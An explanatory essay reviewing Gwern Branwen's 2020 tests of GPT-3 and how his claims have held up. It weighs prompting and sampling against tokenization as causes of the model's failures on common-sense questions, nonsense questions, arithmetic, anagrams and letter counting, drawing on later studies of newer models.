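# Gwern's "GPT-3 Nonfiction" tests and how their claims have held up

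## What Gwern tested and what he claimed

"GPT-3 Nonfiction" is a long web page on which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen collected tests of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Gwern works outside any university or laboratory. He publishes on his own site, gwern.net, and readers support him through Patreon, as he acknowledges in his newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020). He tested the model on word puzzles, logic, common-sense questions and factual questions, and he cared more about why it failed than about its score. He thought most of the failures people were sharing came from how they had prompted the model, or from a few design features that engineers could change. He thought few of them showed that language models cannot know or reason.

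"GPT-3 Nonfiction" seems to have begun as part of its companion page, *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a limited group of outsiders in June 2020 through an API, a service that receives text from a user's program and returns the model's continuation. Gwern had access and started with poetry, which he wrote up on the fiction page. By 15 July that page had reached the community site MetaFilter (*The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, 2020), and in his July newsletter Gwern reported that he had doubled its length as people found new things GPT-3 could do. In the page's introduction, he still promises tests of logic and common sense, and in 2020 he sent readers to an address on that page for his answers to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. His own index, the *'GPT non-fiction' directory*, dates "GPT-3 Nonfiction" to 2020.

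Marcus was one of several critics Gwern was arguing with. Two others, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They gave GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, the words "Three plus five equals", got useless continuations, and concluded that such sums were beyond "any pure LM". Gwern ran their prompts through GPT-3. According to Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, it got the arithmetic right and, "with some cajoling", produced reasonable advice about an angry bear. Michael thought the need for cajoling, if anything, supported Bender and Koller.

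Gwern kept revising both pages for years. In his site's *Changelog* he calls his writing "so incremental", and the Nonfiction page includes links about ChatGPT (2022) and GPT-4o (2024). Any sentence now on either page may therefore reflect hindsight.

### How GPT-3 produces an answer

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 116 times as many as the largest GPT-2. It is a base model, which means OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly web text, but did not train it further to follow instructions. GPT-3 continues the text a user supplies, which is called the prompt. A question alone is a poor prompt for a base model, because a document that opens with a question might continue with an answer, more questions, or a joke.

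The usual remedy in 2020 was a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the real question. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a blog post from that year, used the example prompt that OpenAI suggested for question-answering, which contained several questions about American presidents and baseball, each with a correct full-sentence answer. The examples showed that the document was a list of questions with correct answers, so the most likely continuation was another correct answer. The particular facts in them didn't matter. The examples don't change the model's parameters, and their effect ends once they are removed from the prompt.

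GPT-3 reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, shared between the prompt and the answer. Gwern put the window at 500 to 1,000 words, but the common rule of three English words to four tokens gives about 1,500.

GPT-3 computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next in the text. In a process called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that they again add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they stay the same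 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides by their sum, 0.46, to get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 1.

That matters because an answer takes many draws, and one bad draw can ruin it. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and at each step the right token has probability 0.9 and a single wrong one has 0.1. The model gets the whole answer right about 35% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5.

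OpenAI's interface also had a best-of setting, which generates several complete answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest total probability. For questions with one right answer, Gwern advised either a low temperature with a single try or, for those who could afford it, a high temperature with the best of 20. For fiction, he left the temperature near 1 and used best-of warily, since it made GPT-3 more likely to repeat itself or recite famous poems.

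### The tests

The links on the Nonfiction page, which Gwern's site lists as *Bibliography (168)*, show the range of what he tried or collected:

- anagrams
- parity, which asks whether a string of binary digits has an odd or an even number of 1s
- concept blending, in which the model has to make a new idea out of two given ones
- cleaning up text taken from PDFs, with its broken lines and scanning errors
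- common-sense questions, many of them from critics
- nonsense questions, to find out whether GPT-3 would recognise them as nonsense
- expressions of uncertainty, where his prompt put a label such as "remote" or "highly likely" in front of each answer

"GPT-3 Nonfiction" also has stranger items, including files for the proof-checking program Coq, pictures made of keyboard characters, epigrams and ideas for board games.

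These tests are not a benchmark. Gwern says of the samples on the fiction page that he changed prompts and settings as he went along, that he does not consider the selection strictly scientific, and that he probably printed the better of two attempts, on average. Such samples can show that GPT-3 sometimes does a thing, but they are weak evidence of how often. Success rates have to come from elsewhere, beginning with OpenAI's own paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), whose tests included unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. Gwern was impressed by the paper's results but thought many of them were too low, because the researchers had run many tasks without adjusting prompts and settings to each.

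### Four usual causes of error

The Nonfiction page links to the prompt and token sections of Gwern's fiction page, which contains his general diagnosis of GPT-3's errors. He wrote there that the errors can usually be attributed to one of four problems, which he called "the 4 Horsemen": a short context window, a bad prompt, the encoding of text into tokens, or random sampling. He would consider explanations of the type "language models will never solve X" only after ruling these out.

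A bad prompt leaves it unclear what sort of document the model is supposed to continue. Gwern's example is a question about how many eyes a horse has, which GPT-3 answers with a knock-knock joke. He thought the prompt looked like the start of a joke and that the tester should write a different prompt. He had stronger evidence too. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's researchers had measured a score below chance, and better prompting later raised it above 70%. On translation from French, Reynolds and McDonell found in 2021 that OpenAI's prompt with ten examples did worse than a bare prompt with none, apparently because the format made the examples look like a story to continue. Results like these show that the first score was too low, but they also slightly overstate the model's ability, since anyone who tries many prompts on a test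 and reports the best has fitted the prompt to the test.

As the arithmetic above suggests, random sampling can miss the right token even when it is the most probable one. The API also offered token probabilities, which let a tester check for this directly. When Gwern checked them on parity, 0 and 1 stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, so changing the temperature could not have fixed the failure.

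GPT-3's short context window made it lose the beginning of any long text and limited how many examples it could be given. The window was short because the computation in models of this type grows with the square of the text's length. Gwern labelled the problem "fixable" and pointed to many proposals for getting round it.

GPT-3 uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that gives a common word its own token and splits a rarer one into pieces. The model receives the tokens but not the letters inside them, which makes tasks that depend on spelling, digits or sound harder. Developers accept this because BPE can fit up to three times as much text into the context window as plain characters would. Two of the four causes, the encoding and the limited window, are therefore linked. Gwern thought that with a window of 60,000 tokens, a developer could use 40,000 of them for plain characters.

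A user could do something about prompts and sampling the same afternoon. The window and the encoding were in OpenAI's hands.

Gwern applied this elimination when he asked GPT-3 to explain a joke in which the television channel Adult Swim calls its shops "Brick and Morty", after its cartoon *Rick and Morty*. GPT-3 named the cartoon and the phrase "brick and mortar", but then said the pun was on a brick-and-mortar store and a brick in a building. He had included three good worked examples in the prompt and set best-of to its maximum of 20, so a vague request or an unlucky sample was unlikely to explain the failure. Gwern suspected the encoding. He may be right, but he also notes that GPT-4, which still used BPE, later explained the joke more convincingly.

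Besides naming the four causes, he advised getting the model to write out its steps, as an "inner monologue" or a dialogue. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't solve a problem in one pass if the problem needs more sequential steps than that pass allows, even if it could manage each step separately. Written steps become part of the text, so the next pass can build on them. Users had already got GPT-3 to solve a simple mathematics problem this way, as a conversation with an anime character, after it had failed to answer in one go.

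### The claims

Reduced to statements that later evidence can support or undermine, Gwern's position comes to eight claims. Four concern what a user could fix with prompts and settings:

1. Many reported failures disappear when someone rewrites the prompt or adds solved examples, with the model unchanged.
2. On questions with one right answer, random sampling hides things the model knows, and a low temperature or best-of brings them out.
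3. Some problems that GPT-3 cannot solve in one go become solvable when it writes out the steps.
4. Some of the damage from BPE yields to a change of format: anagrams improve with spaces between the letters, and arithmetic improves with commas in the numbers.

Two concern what bigger models or better engineering would fix:

5. Larger models trained in much the same way will go on improving, and weaknesses that seemed to call for new architectures will fade. On a fair reading these include common sense and logic.
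6. A longer context window will remove the failures that come from short memory.

One concerns what neither prompts nor scale would fix while BPE remained:

7. No prompt will make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and "scaling will deliver only minor improvements". The cure is to change the encoding.

The last is a rule about evidence:

8. A failed prompt does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, or, in Gwern's heading, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence".

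Gwern did not think that good prompts and more parameters would fix everything. Among the tokenization failures, he expected them to fix anagrams and sums but not rhyme. In a later retrospective passage on the fiction page, next to a remark he dates to June 2024, he allows that scale can solve rhyme "to some degree", because larger models memorise more pairs of rhyming words, though he still prefers to fix the encoding.

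Not all eight claims can be dated securely to 2020. Readers were quoting the passage behind claim 8 that year, and in it Gwern blames poor prompts, too few examples and bad sampling settings, so the core of claims 1 and 2 dates from 2020 too. Scaling was a headline subject of his newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020), and in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admits that he had expected returns to diminish before GPT-3. In the July newsletter he mentions users who were summarising text to get round the context window. His index lists a 2020 comment by another user who had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, so people were already using written-out steps that year, whenever Gwern wrote his explanation for why they work. There is no similar evidence for dating the rhyme prediction. Gwern cites papers from 2021 and 2022 in the paragraphs around it, so it is safer to treat it as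 a forecast about the models that came after those than as a prediction from the first weeks of GPT-3.

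## Common sense and facts: were the prompts and sampling to blame?

GPT-3 continues whatever kind of document its prompt resembles, so a strange question is likely to get a strange answer. In *GPT 3*, Gwern suggests that anyone whose prompt isn't working imagine receiving it by email out of the blue, and ask whether they would take it for a joke, a troll or spam. He also warns against irrelevant details. Writers, even of fiction, seldom mention things that have no bearing on what follows, so a model trained on their writing tends to make the detail relevant. Typing errors cause a similar problem, because careless text usually continues to be careless.

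A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that the right answer was an unlikely continuation of that document. Telling these apart takes more than one prompt and more than one sample.

### What samples can prove

Gwern judges a model's knowledge by "whether any prompt works", and the same reasoning applies to samples. Suppose GPT-3 answers a question correctly with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of ten samples is correct is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A critic who samples once will probably report a failure, while an enthusiast who samples ten times with the same model and question will almost certainly report a success. The enthusiast is right that the model has the knowledge, but someone who asks once will still get a wrong answer 70% of the time.

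A success also has to beat guessing. Ten random guesses at a yes/no question include the right answer 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so one correct "no" among ten samples is not evidence of knowledge. In early 2022 the economist Gary Smith reported asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two replies were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended, followed by a question about whether he had a TV. The one "no" is not enough to credit GPT-3 with knowledge of stairs.

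Guesses can also favor one position. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 five questions about which of two objects was heavier, and it got four right. But it named the second object every time, and its one mistake, that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, came on the only question where the heavier object was first. Those five answers can't show whether GPT-3 knew the weights or just picked the last object mentioned. Open questions are easier to judge. GPT-3 also correctly told Lacker that Capablanca beat Lasker to become world chess champion, a name it would be very unlikely to guess by luck.

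Another problem is that someone has to pick the right answer out of the ten. If the tester picks it, the result partly reflects the tester's knowledge. The best-of setting avoids this by using the model's own probabilities to choose.

Best-of can even find answers that temperature zero misses. At temperature zero, the software takes the likeliest token at each step and can't go back. Suppose the first token is "Perhaps" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4. The model can continue "Perhaps" in many ways, the likeliest with probability 0.3, but it nearly always continues "No" in the same way, with probability 0.9. Temperature zero picks "Perhaps" and ends with an answer whose total probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the answer that starts with "No" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Twenty samples at temperature 1 will almost certainly include the "No" answer, and best-of will keep it.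 Gwern had this in mind when he wrote that best-of may overcome errors from "sampling or myopia" on questions with one correct answer. But generating twenty samples takes twenty times as much computation, and if the model's most probable answer is wrong, best-of will return that wrong answer more often.

### Marcus and Davis's tests

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the best-known examples of GPT-3's common-sense failures. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, argued that GPT-3's grasp of the world is often so far off that "you can never really trust what it says". Their complaint is about reliability, while Gwern's slogan is about whether GPT-3 has the knowledge at all, so both could be right.

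Marcus and Davis (2020) put their full set of tests online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 runs from August 2020. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them, nearly all at two temperatures, 0 and the 0.7 that he preferred for his own purposes. They graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

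Marcus and Davis rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of how many there were. Some of the remaining prompts are near-duplicates.

In one prompt, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." and added a moral about knowing what you drink. Marcus and Davis counted this as a failure and pointed out that shops sell cranberry-grape juice. But the prompt reads like a poisoning story. They had used the same wording with bleach, and counted it as a success when GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital.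 The moral also suggests that the model was writing a cautionary tale. This excuses only part of the error, since a competent author of cautionary tales would know that grape juice is harmless and use that in the story.

In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 has to finish a sentence about moving it to the living room. At temperature 0, GPT-3's answer was to remove the door, saw it in half with a table saw and take away the top half. At 0.7, its answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted. GPT-3 could therefore produce a sensible answer, but didn't at temperature 0, the setting that people recommend for factual questions.

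Gwern reads the exercise as a warning against testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon. The game's makers had trained its model further on adventure stories, changed the sampling, and offered no best-of setting. Gwern notes that when Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions the game had got wrong, it "solved half of them" (the share was 45%). But some of that improvement would have happened without the switch, because a randomly sampled model will get some of the questions it missed right when asked again. The results also don't show how many of the remaining failures a better prompt would have fixed, because the runs used the original wording.

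The list is more informative about sampling. Leaving aside one repeat of a mistyped prompt, it opens with 22 different prompts, mostly about everyday objects. GPT-3 succeeded on 14 of the 22 at temperature 0, but on only 2 of 21 at 0.7 (Summers-Stay ran one prompt only at temperature 0). Gwern had predicted a gap in this direction, and it was large. Many of the failures at 0.7 began well and then wandered off. In one, GPT-3 correctly moved a sack of potatoes to reach the flour, but then added that someone had stolen the butter. The comparison favors temperature 0 a little, because Marcus and Davis didn't mark GPT-3 down for its tendency to repeat the prompt at that setting, and repetitive text has less room for new mistakes. Still, random sampling made GPT-3 much less successful on these prompts, although the sawn-off door shows that lowering the temperature didn't always prevent failure.

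### Nonsense questions

Lacker's post did as much as Marcus and Davis's article to give GPT-3 a reputation for lacking common sense. He found that it would answer any question. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. The last error at least shows some knowledge of who ruled at the time, and Lacker thought GPT-3's wrong answers about presidents were, in a sense, good guesses.

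He also thought his prompt was the likely cause. Every question in it was sensible and had a confident answer, which made GPT-3 unlikely to reply that a question was nonsense. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, added two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction saying that a "brilliant AI" answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected the question about bonks.

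Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He added more examples of sensible and nonsense questions and set the temperature to 0. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones, well above chance. It also distinguished between similar questions, rejecting one about how many eyes a foot has but answering that a chicken has two and a spider has eight. GPT-3 already had an ability that Lacker's prompt had hidden, and a few lines of text brought it out without further training.

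GPT-3 also rejected some sensible questions. At first it rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of the questions in his prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and the error went away. (The score of 29 counts that question as correct.) He then rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions that shared some of their words. GPT-3 rejected six of these eight, including how to spackle a wall and why Hawaii has so many rainbows. He kept rewording after failures, so six in eight isn't a fair estimate of how often GPT-3 makes this mistake, but the rejections do suggest that it was partly matching words from the examples.

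Two years later, Davis (2022) suspected instead that this kind of prompt separated ordinary questions from unusual ones. He gave GPT-3 three options: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. It answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which is an odd question with a plain answer. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven questions it did try to answer, it got five right. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

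He tried only two wordings, so by Gwern's rule a better one might exist. But his result agrees with those from Sabeti's rewritten questions, and together they show that the prompt got GPT-3 to reject nonsense without making it reliable at recognizing it.

### Is "any prompt" a fair standard?

If testers must try every prompt before concluding that GPT-3 doesn't know something, no failure will ever count against the model, because nobody can try them all.

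Gwern replies that we already treat people this way. A psychologist who gives a child an IQ test first has to win the child's trust and check that the child speaks the language, because failing such a test on purpose is much easier than acing it by accident. About 4% of survey respondents agree that lizard-people rule the earth, out of boredom, mischief or confusion, and we don't conclude that they are mindless. Gwern asks critics of GPT-3 to take the same care by trying several approaches, checking the settings, and looking at where an answer goes wrong before they announce what language models can't do.

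A search that should have found knowledge but didn't is evidence that the knowledge is absent, though not proof. A psychologist who has won a child's trust and asked the question several ways will eventually conclude that the child can't do long division. Gwern reasoned the same way about parity, when adding examples made no difference. His slogan that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence rightly rules out inferring a permanent limit from one bad answer.

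It doesn't answer the other half of the objection, that needing the right words is itself a sign of weak understanding. A person who knows how to spackle a wall knows it whether or not someone has just used a nonsense phrase like "sporkle a morgle". Gwern compares GPT-3 to a cat that performs a trick perfectly once and ignores you the next time, where the problem is "not that it can't but that it won't". That distinction makes sense for a cat, which has other things it wants to do. The closest equivalent for GPT-3 is continuing the wrong sort of document. That probably explains some of its failures on Marcus and Davis's stories, but it seems a poor explanation for the rainbows, where the prompt included plain instructions for handling a sensible question and GPT-3 still didn't follow them.

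### Later models

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried Marcus's old prompts on the newest version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they are graded. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it credit for four and a half. It now completed the dining table prompt by having the legs taken off, and the cranberry juice prompt by having the person merely take a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste.

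Alexander also reworded some of the remaining failures. Marcus had wanted the sentence "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to end with "English", but GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". Alexander thought "Spanish" was the better guess, since Americans don't tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he began instead with "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is", GPT-3 wrote that it was most likely English. He had to reword a question about keys left in a pub twice before GPT-3 answered it correctly. This is Gwern's method, and the Trenton result supports him. The keys result is less convincing, because Alexander knew the answer and stopped rewording when GPT-3 gave it.

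Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures and so could detect improvement but not decline. They reran about 80 of their own prompts, including the ones GPT-3 had got right, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, or 50%, against 45% in 2020, and called the improvement slight. Some answers had got worse. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that six frogs, minus two, plus three, makes seven, but gave five in 2022.

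Davis and Marcus are right about selection, but their comparison is flawed. The 2020 figure mixes runs at temperature 0 with runs at 0.7, while the 2022 figure covers only 0.7. Both lists begin with the same 22 prompts. At 0.7, the old model succeeded on 2 of 21 and the new one on 8 of 22, even though Davis and Marcus graded the new one more strictly on style. That looks like much more than a slight improvement. But the old model at temperature 0 succeeded on 14 of 22. On these prompts, changing one setting in 2020 improved the results more than two years of development did, so the critics' own data are strong evidence for Gwern's view of sampling.

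The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Alexander called his post a bet on size and described the new model as bigger. But OpenAI had also given the newer GPT-3 instruction tuning, which is further training on examples written by about 40 contractors. It teaches a model to answer a request, where a base model would continue the text. The rerun can't separate the effect of size from the effect of tuning. Gwern had suggested that researchers without time to repair their prompts could fine-tune a model on many tasks at once, which "ought to do at least as well as the correct prompts would". Instruction tuning is close to that. If it caused most of the gain, then Gwern was right that the model already had most of the knowledge, but the improvement came from OpenAI's training rather than from users writing better prompts.

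When Smith repeated his questions in March 2022, the silly answers were gone. He suspected that the contractors were correcting them by hand, some of them overnight. OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. Alexander had worried about the same thing, so he tried a similar new example alongside each of Marcus's prompts. He found no sign that anyone had patched the originals.

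In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus as agreeing that, for any given example, the probability of a correct answer had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But Marcus saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. In February 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that GPT-4 got most of Marcus's GPT-3 problems right. The prompts had been online for years, with comments explaining the correct answers, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the prompts are bad evidence for a permanent limit on language models. They are also of little use for measuring how often a model is wrong about ordinary facts, which is the main issue in Marcus and Davis's complaint about trust.

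Short context, the other cause on Gwern's list that a bigger budget could fix, explains almost none of these failures. Lacker thought GPT-3 seemed to have a limited short-term memory. He put two pencils in an imaginary box, took one out and added a frog, and GPT-3's answer was that the box contained a frog. It left out the remaining pencil even though the conversation fits easily into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, as does every one of Marcus and Davis's stories. Where the window was the obstacle, as with long documents, Gwern was right to call the problem fixable. In 2024 Google offered a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of a million tokens, nearly 500 times as long as GPT-3's and enough for several novels.

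## Arithmetic, spelling and rhyme: was tokenization to blame?

GPT-3 was much worse at sums, anagrams and rhymes than its other writing would suggest, and Gwern blamed byte-pair encoding (BPE). Unlike a story about grape juice, these tasks depend on individual digits, letters or sounds.

### How BPE hides letters and digits

Engineers build a BPE vocabulary before they train the model. The software starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. It encodes new text by applying the same joins in the same order.

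Suppose the sample is four words: "the", "then", "they" and "this". The most common pair is *t* and *h*, which occurs four times, so "th" becomes a token. The next most common pair is "th" and "e", which occurs three times, so "the" also becomes a token. If the software stops there, "then" is split into the|n and "this" into th|i|s. "The" and "this" begin with the same two letters but share no token. The model receives only an arbitrary number for each token, so it can't tell from the numbers that the two words start alike and has to learn that indirectly, from how people use the words.

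Real vocabularies have the same effect on rhyme. Gwern pointed out that two words with similar spelling and sound may share no tokens, so a model may have to memorize which tokens rhyme, pair by pair.

Tokenization splits numbers even more strangely. Gwern's example is 70710, which can be one token or several different sequences of smaller ones. In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist checked every number up to 9999 and found that 2500 is a single token, 3500 is 35|00 and 4500 is 4|500. About 45% of three-digit numbers are one token and the rest are two, with no obvious pattern. This should make arithmetic harder, because the rule for adding two numbers depends on where they are split. But nostalgebraist was puzzled that GPT-3 wrote very well even though splitting words this way seemed just as limiting.

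### The evidence from 2020

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each arithmetic type and 10,000 common words for each letter puzzle. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored as follows:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Removing punctuation inserted between a word's letters | 67.2% |
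| Anagrams with the first two and last two letters in place | 39.7% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 37.9% |
| Anagrams with only the first and last letters in place | 15.1% |
| Reversing a word spelled backwards | 0.4% |

GPT-3 hadn't simply memorized the sums. The researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

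The letter puzzles fit Gwern's explanation fairly well. GPT-3 did best on the one where punctuation separated the letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the punctuation also splits most of the letters into separate tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because deleting punctuation is easier than unscrambling a word however the text is encoded.

Changing the format of a single task is a better test. Matt Brockman, another early user, ran thousands of sums and found that GPT-3 became several times more accurate when he put commas in the numbers. Dollar signs helped a little more. In a dialogue Gwern had written, GPT-3 failed badly at a sum without commas but often got it exactly right with them. For anagrams, he put a space between the letters so that each letter would be the same token in the scrambled word and the answer. He reported a considerable improvement but gave no success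 rate.

He also noticed a problem with the comma result. People who write out sums often use commas, so a prompt with commas may just look more like text in which sums are correct.

### Why it matters where the cuts fall

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI replaced the irregular number tokens. The new vocabulary has a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123|456|7, whereas commas, which are placed from the right, would split it into 1|234|567.

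Place values line up only when a number is split into three-digit tokens starting from the right. The last token then always counts units, the one before it thousands, and the one before that millions. When the split starts from the left, the token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but for 12,300,000 in 12345678, because its value depends on how many digits come after it.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured how much tokenization affects addition. They tested GPT-3.5 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, at temperature 0 and with up to eight solved examples. It got 75.6% right when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when the same numbers had commas. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

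Singh and Strouse then tested whether commas helped because numbers with commas are more familiar. They replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, so that 8302080 became 8#302#080, and accuracy stayed about as high as with commas. Hardly anyone writes numbers with hash signs, so familiarity can't explain most of the gain. Separators also make the text longer, which gives the model more computation before it finishes the answer. To test whether this explained the gain, they added separators that still grouped the digits from the left, and in another test added extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

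The errors show the mechanism even more clearly. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, splitting from the left turns the numbers being added into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer into 118|315|36. The leading tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, or 1183 after the carry. The answer's first token holds only three digits, so the fourth moves into the next token, and the later token boundaries no longer line up with those in the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than either number, as it is here, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right, and its wrong answers nearly always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer was no longer than the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did almost as well with plain numbers as with commas.

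Singh and Strouse also got GPT-3.5 to copy out the problem with commas before solving it, which recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The model could convert between the formats, but did so only when the prompt's examples showed it how.

This strongly supports Gwern's claim that some arithmetic failures came from the encoding and that users could fix them by reformatting. It isn't quite a test of GPT-3, whose number tokens were less regular, but commas would have removed that irregularity too. But formatting has limits. T5, a smaller model, learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits when its training labelled each digit with its place, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2". No version of T5, whatever its size, learned a rule that worked regardless of the numbers' length.

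### Long arithmetic in newer models

The gap between formats shrank in GPT-4's June 2023 version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They suggest larger models are better at overcoming a bad encoding. That's plausible, but OpenAI hasn't said how the versions differ.

Language models were still weak at adding long numbers in 2025. Misaligning digits or failing to carry accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Misaligned digits are what one would expect if tokenization were still causing errors, though models can fail to carry with any encoding.

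*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on 44 combinations of task and number format, including arithmetic, comparisons, conversions and picking out digits. GPT-5.4 got 76.6% right on numbers of ordinary length and 40.2% on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning fell from 92.5% to 63.4%. With long reasoning, Gemini 3 scored 85.0% on the longer numbers, using about 21 times as many tokens, but did slightly worse on the shorter ones, at 86.4%. These scores are averages over very different tasks, so they don't measure addition alone. All three companies have since released newer models.

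Ni credits some of the differences between the models to their tokenizers. Claude, for example, could accurately compare much longer decimals than the other two. But the models also differ in size, training data and much else, and Ni didn't test the same model with different encodings. The 2024 experiment is still better evidence about tokenization.

### Counting and rearranging letters

In the years after GPT-3, the best-known spelling error by language models was miscounting the *r*'s in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into straw|berry, so the model needs to have learned how many *r*'s each piece contains. The question is now so famous that a right answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters, since the answer may have been in its training data.

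In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, count one letter in random strings of two letters, such as *a* and *b*. They used 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. With written-out steps, the model counted the *a*'s correctly in 2.0% of strings of 30 to 40 letters. Giving each letter its own token raised that to 56.1%. On strings of 10 to 20 letters, the same change raised accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8%.

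Without written-out steps, separating the letters raised accuracy on the long strings only from 6.4% to 7.9%. The encoding was one obstacle, and the amount of work was another. The exact format also mattered. Plain spaces, which Gwern had used for anagrams, raised the 2.0% accuracy to only 10.9%.

Reversing letters is closer to solving an anagram. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini correctly reversed 46.0% of random strings of 5 to 10 letters, and 70.0% when the letters came as a list. At 25 to 30 letters, it reversed only 0.4% of strings and 4.7% of lists. This is good evidence that separating letters helps a model rearrange them, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The evidence for Gwern's specific claim about GPT-3 and anagrams is still mostly his own trials.

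Models have also learned a good deal of spelling without any change of format. GPT-2's internal representations of words held enough information to spell only about a third of them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 could form an acronym from the second letter of each word in a list with 99.9% accuracy. A model that uses BPE has to learn the spelling of each token, but this is feasible for ordinary words, so BPE doesn't make letters permanently inaccessible. Random strings remained harder. In counting tests by Zhang and colleagues, o1 was only about 50% accurate on strings of 30 to 40 letters.

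### Another explanation: probable answers

The same group had earlier proposed a different cause for many of these failures. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict text does better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 is much more common in web text than 29.

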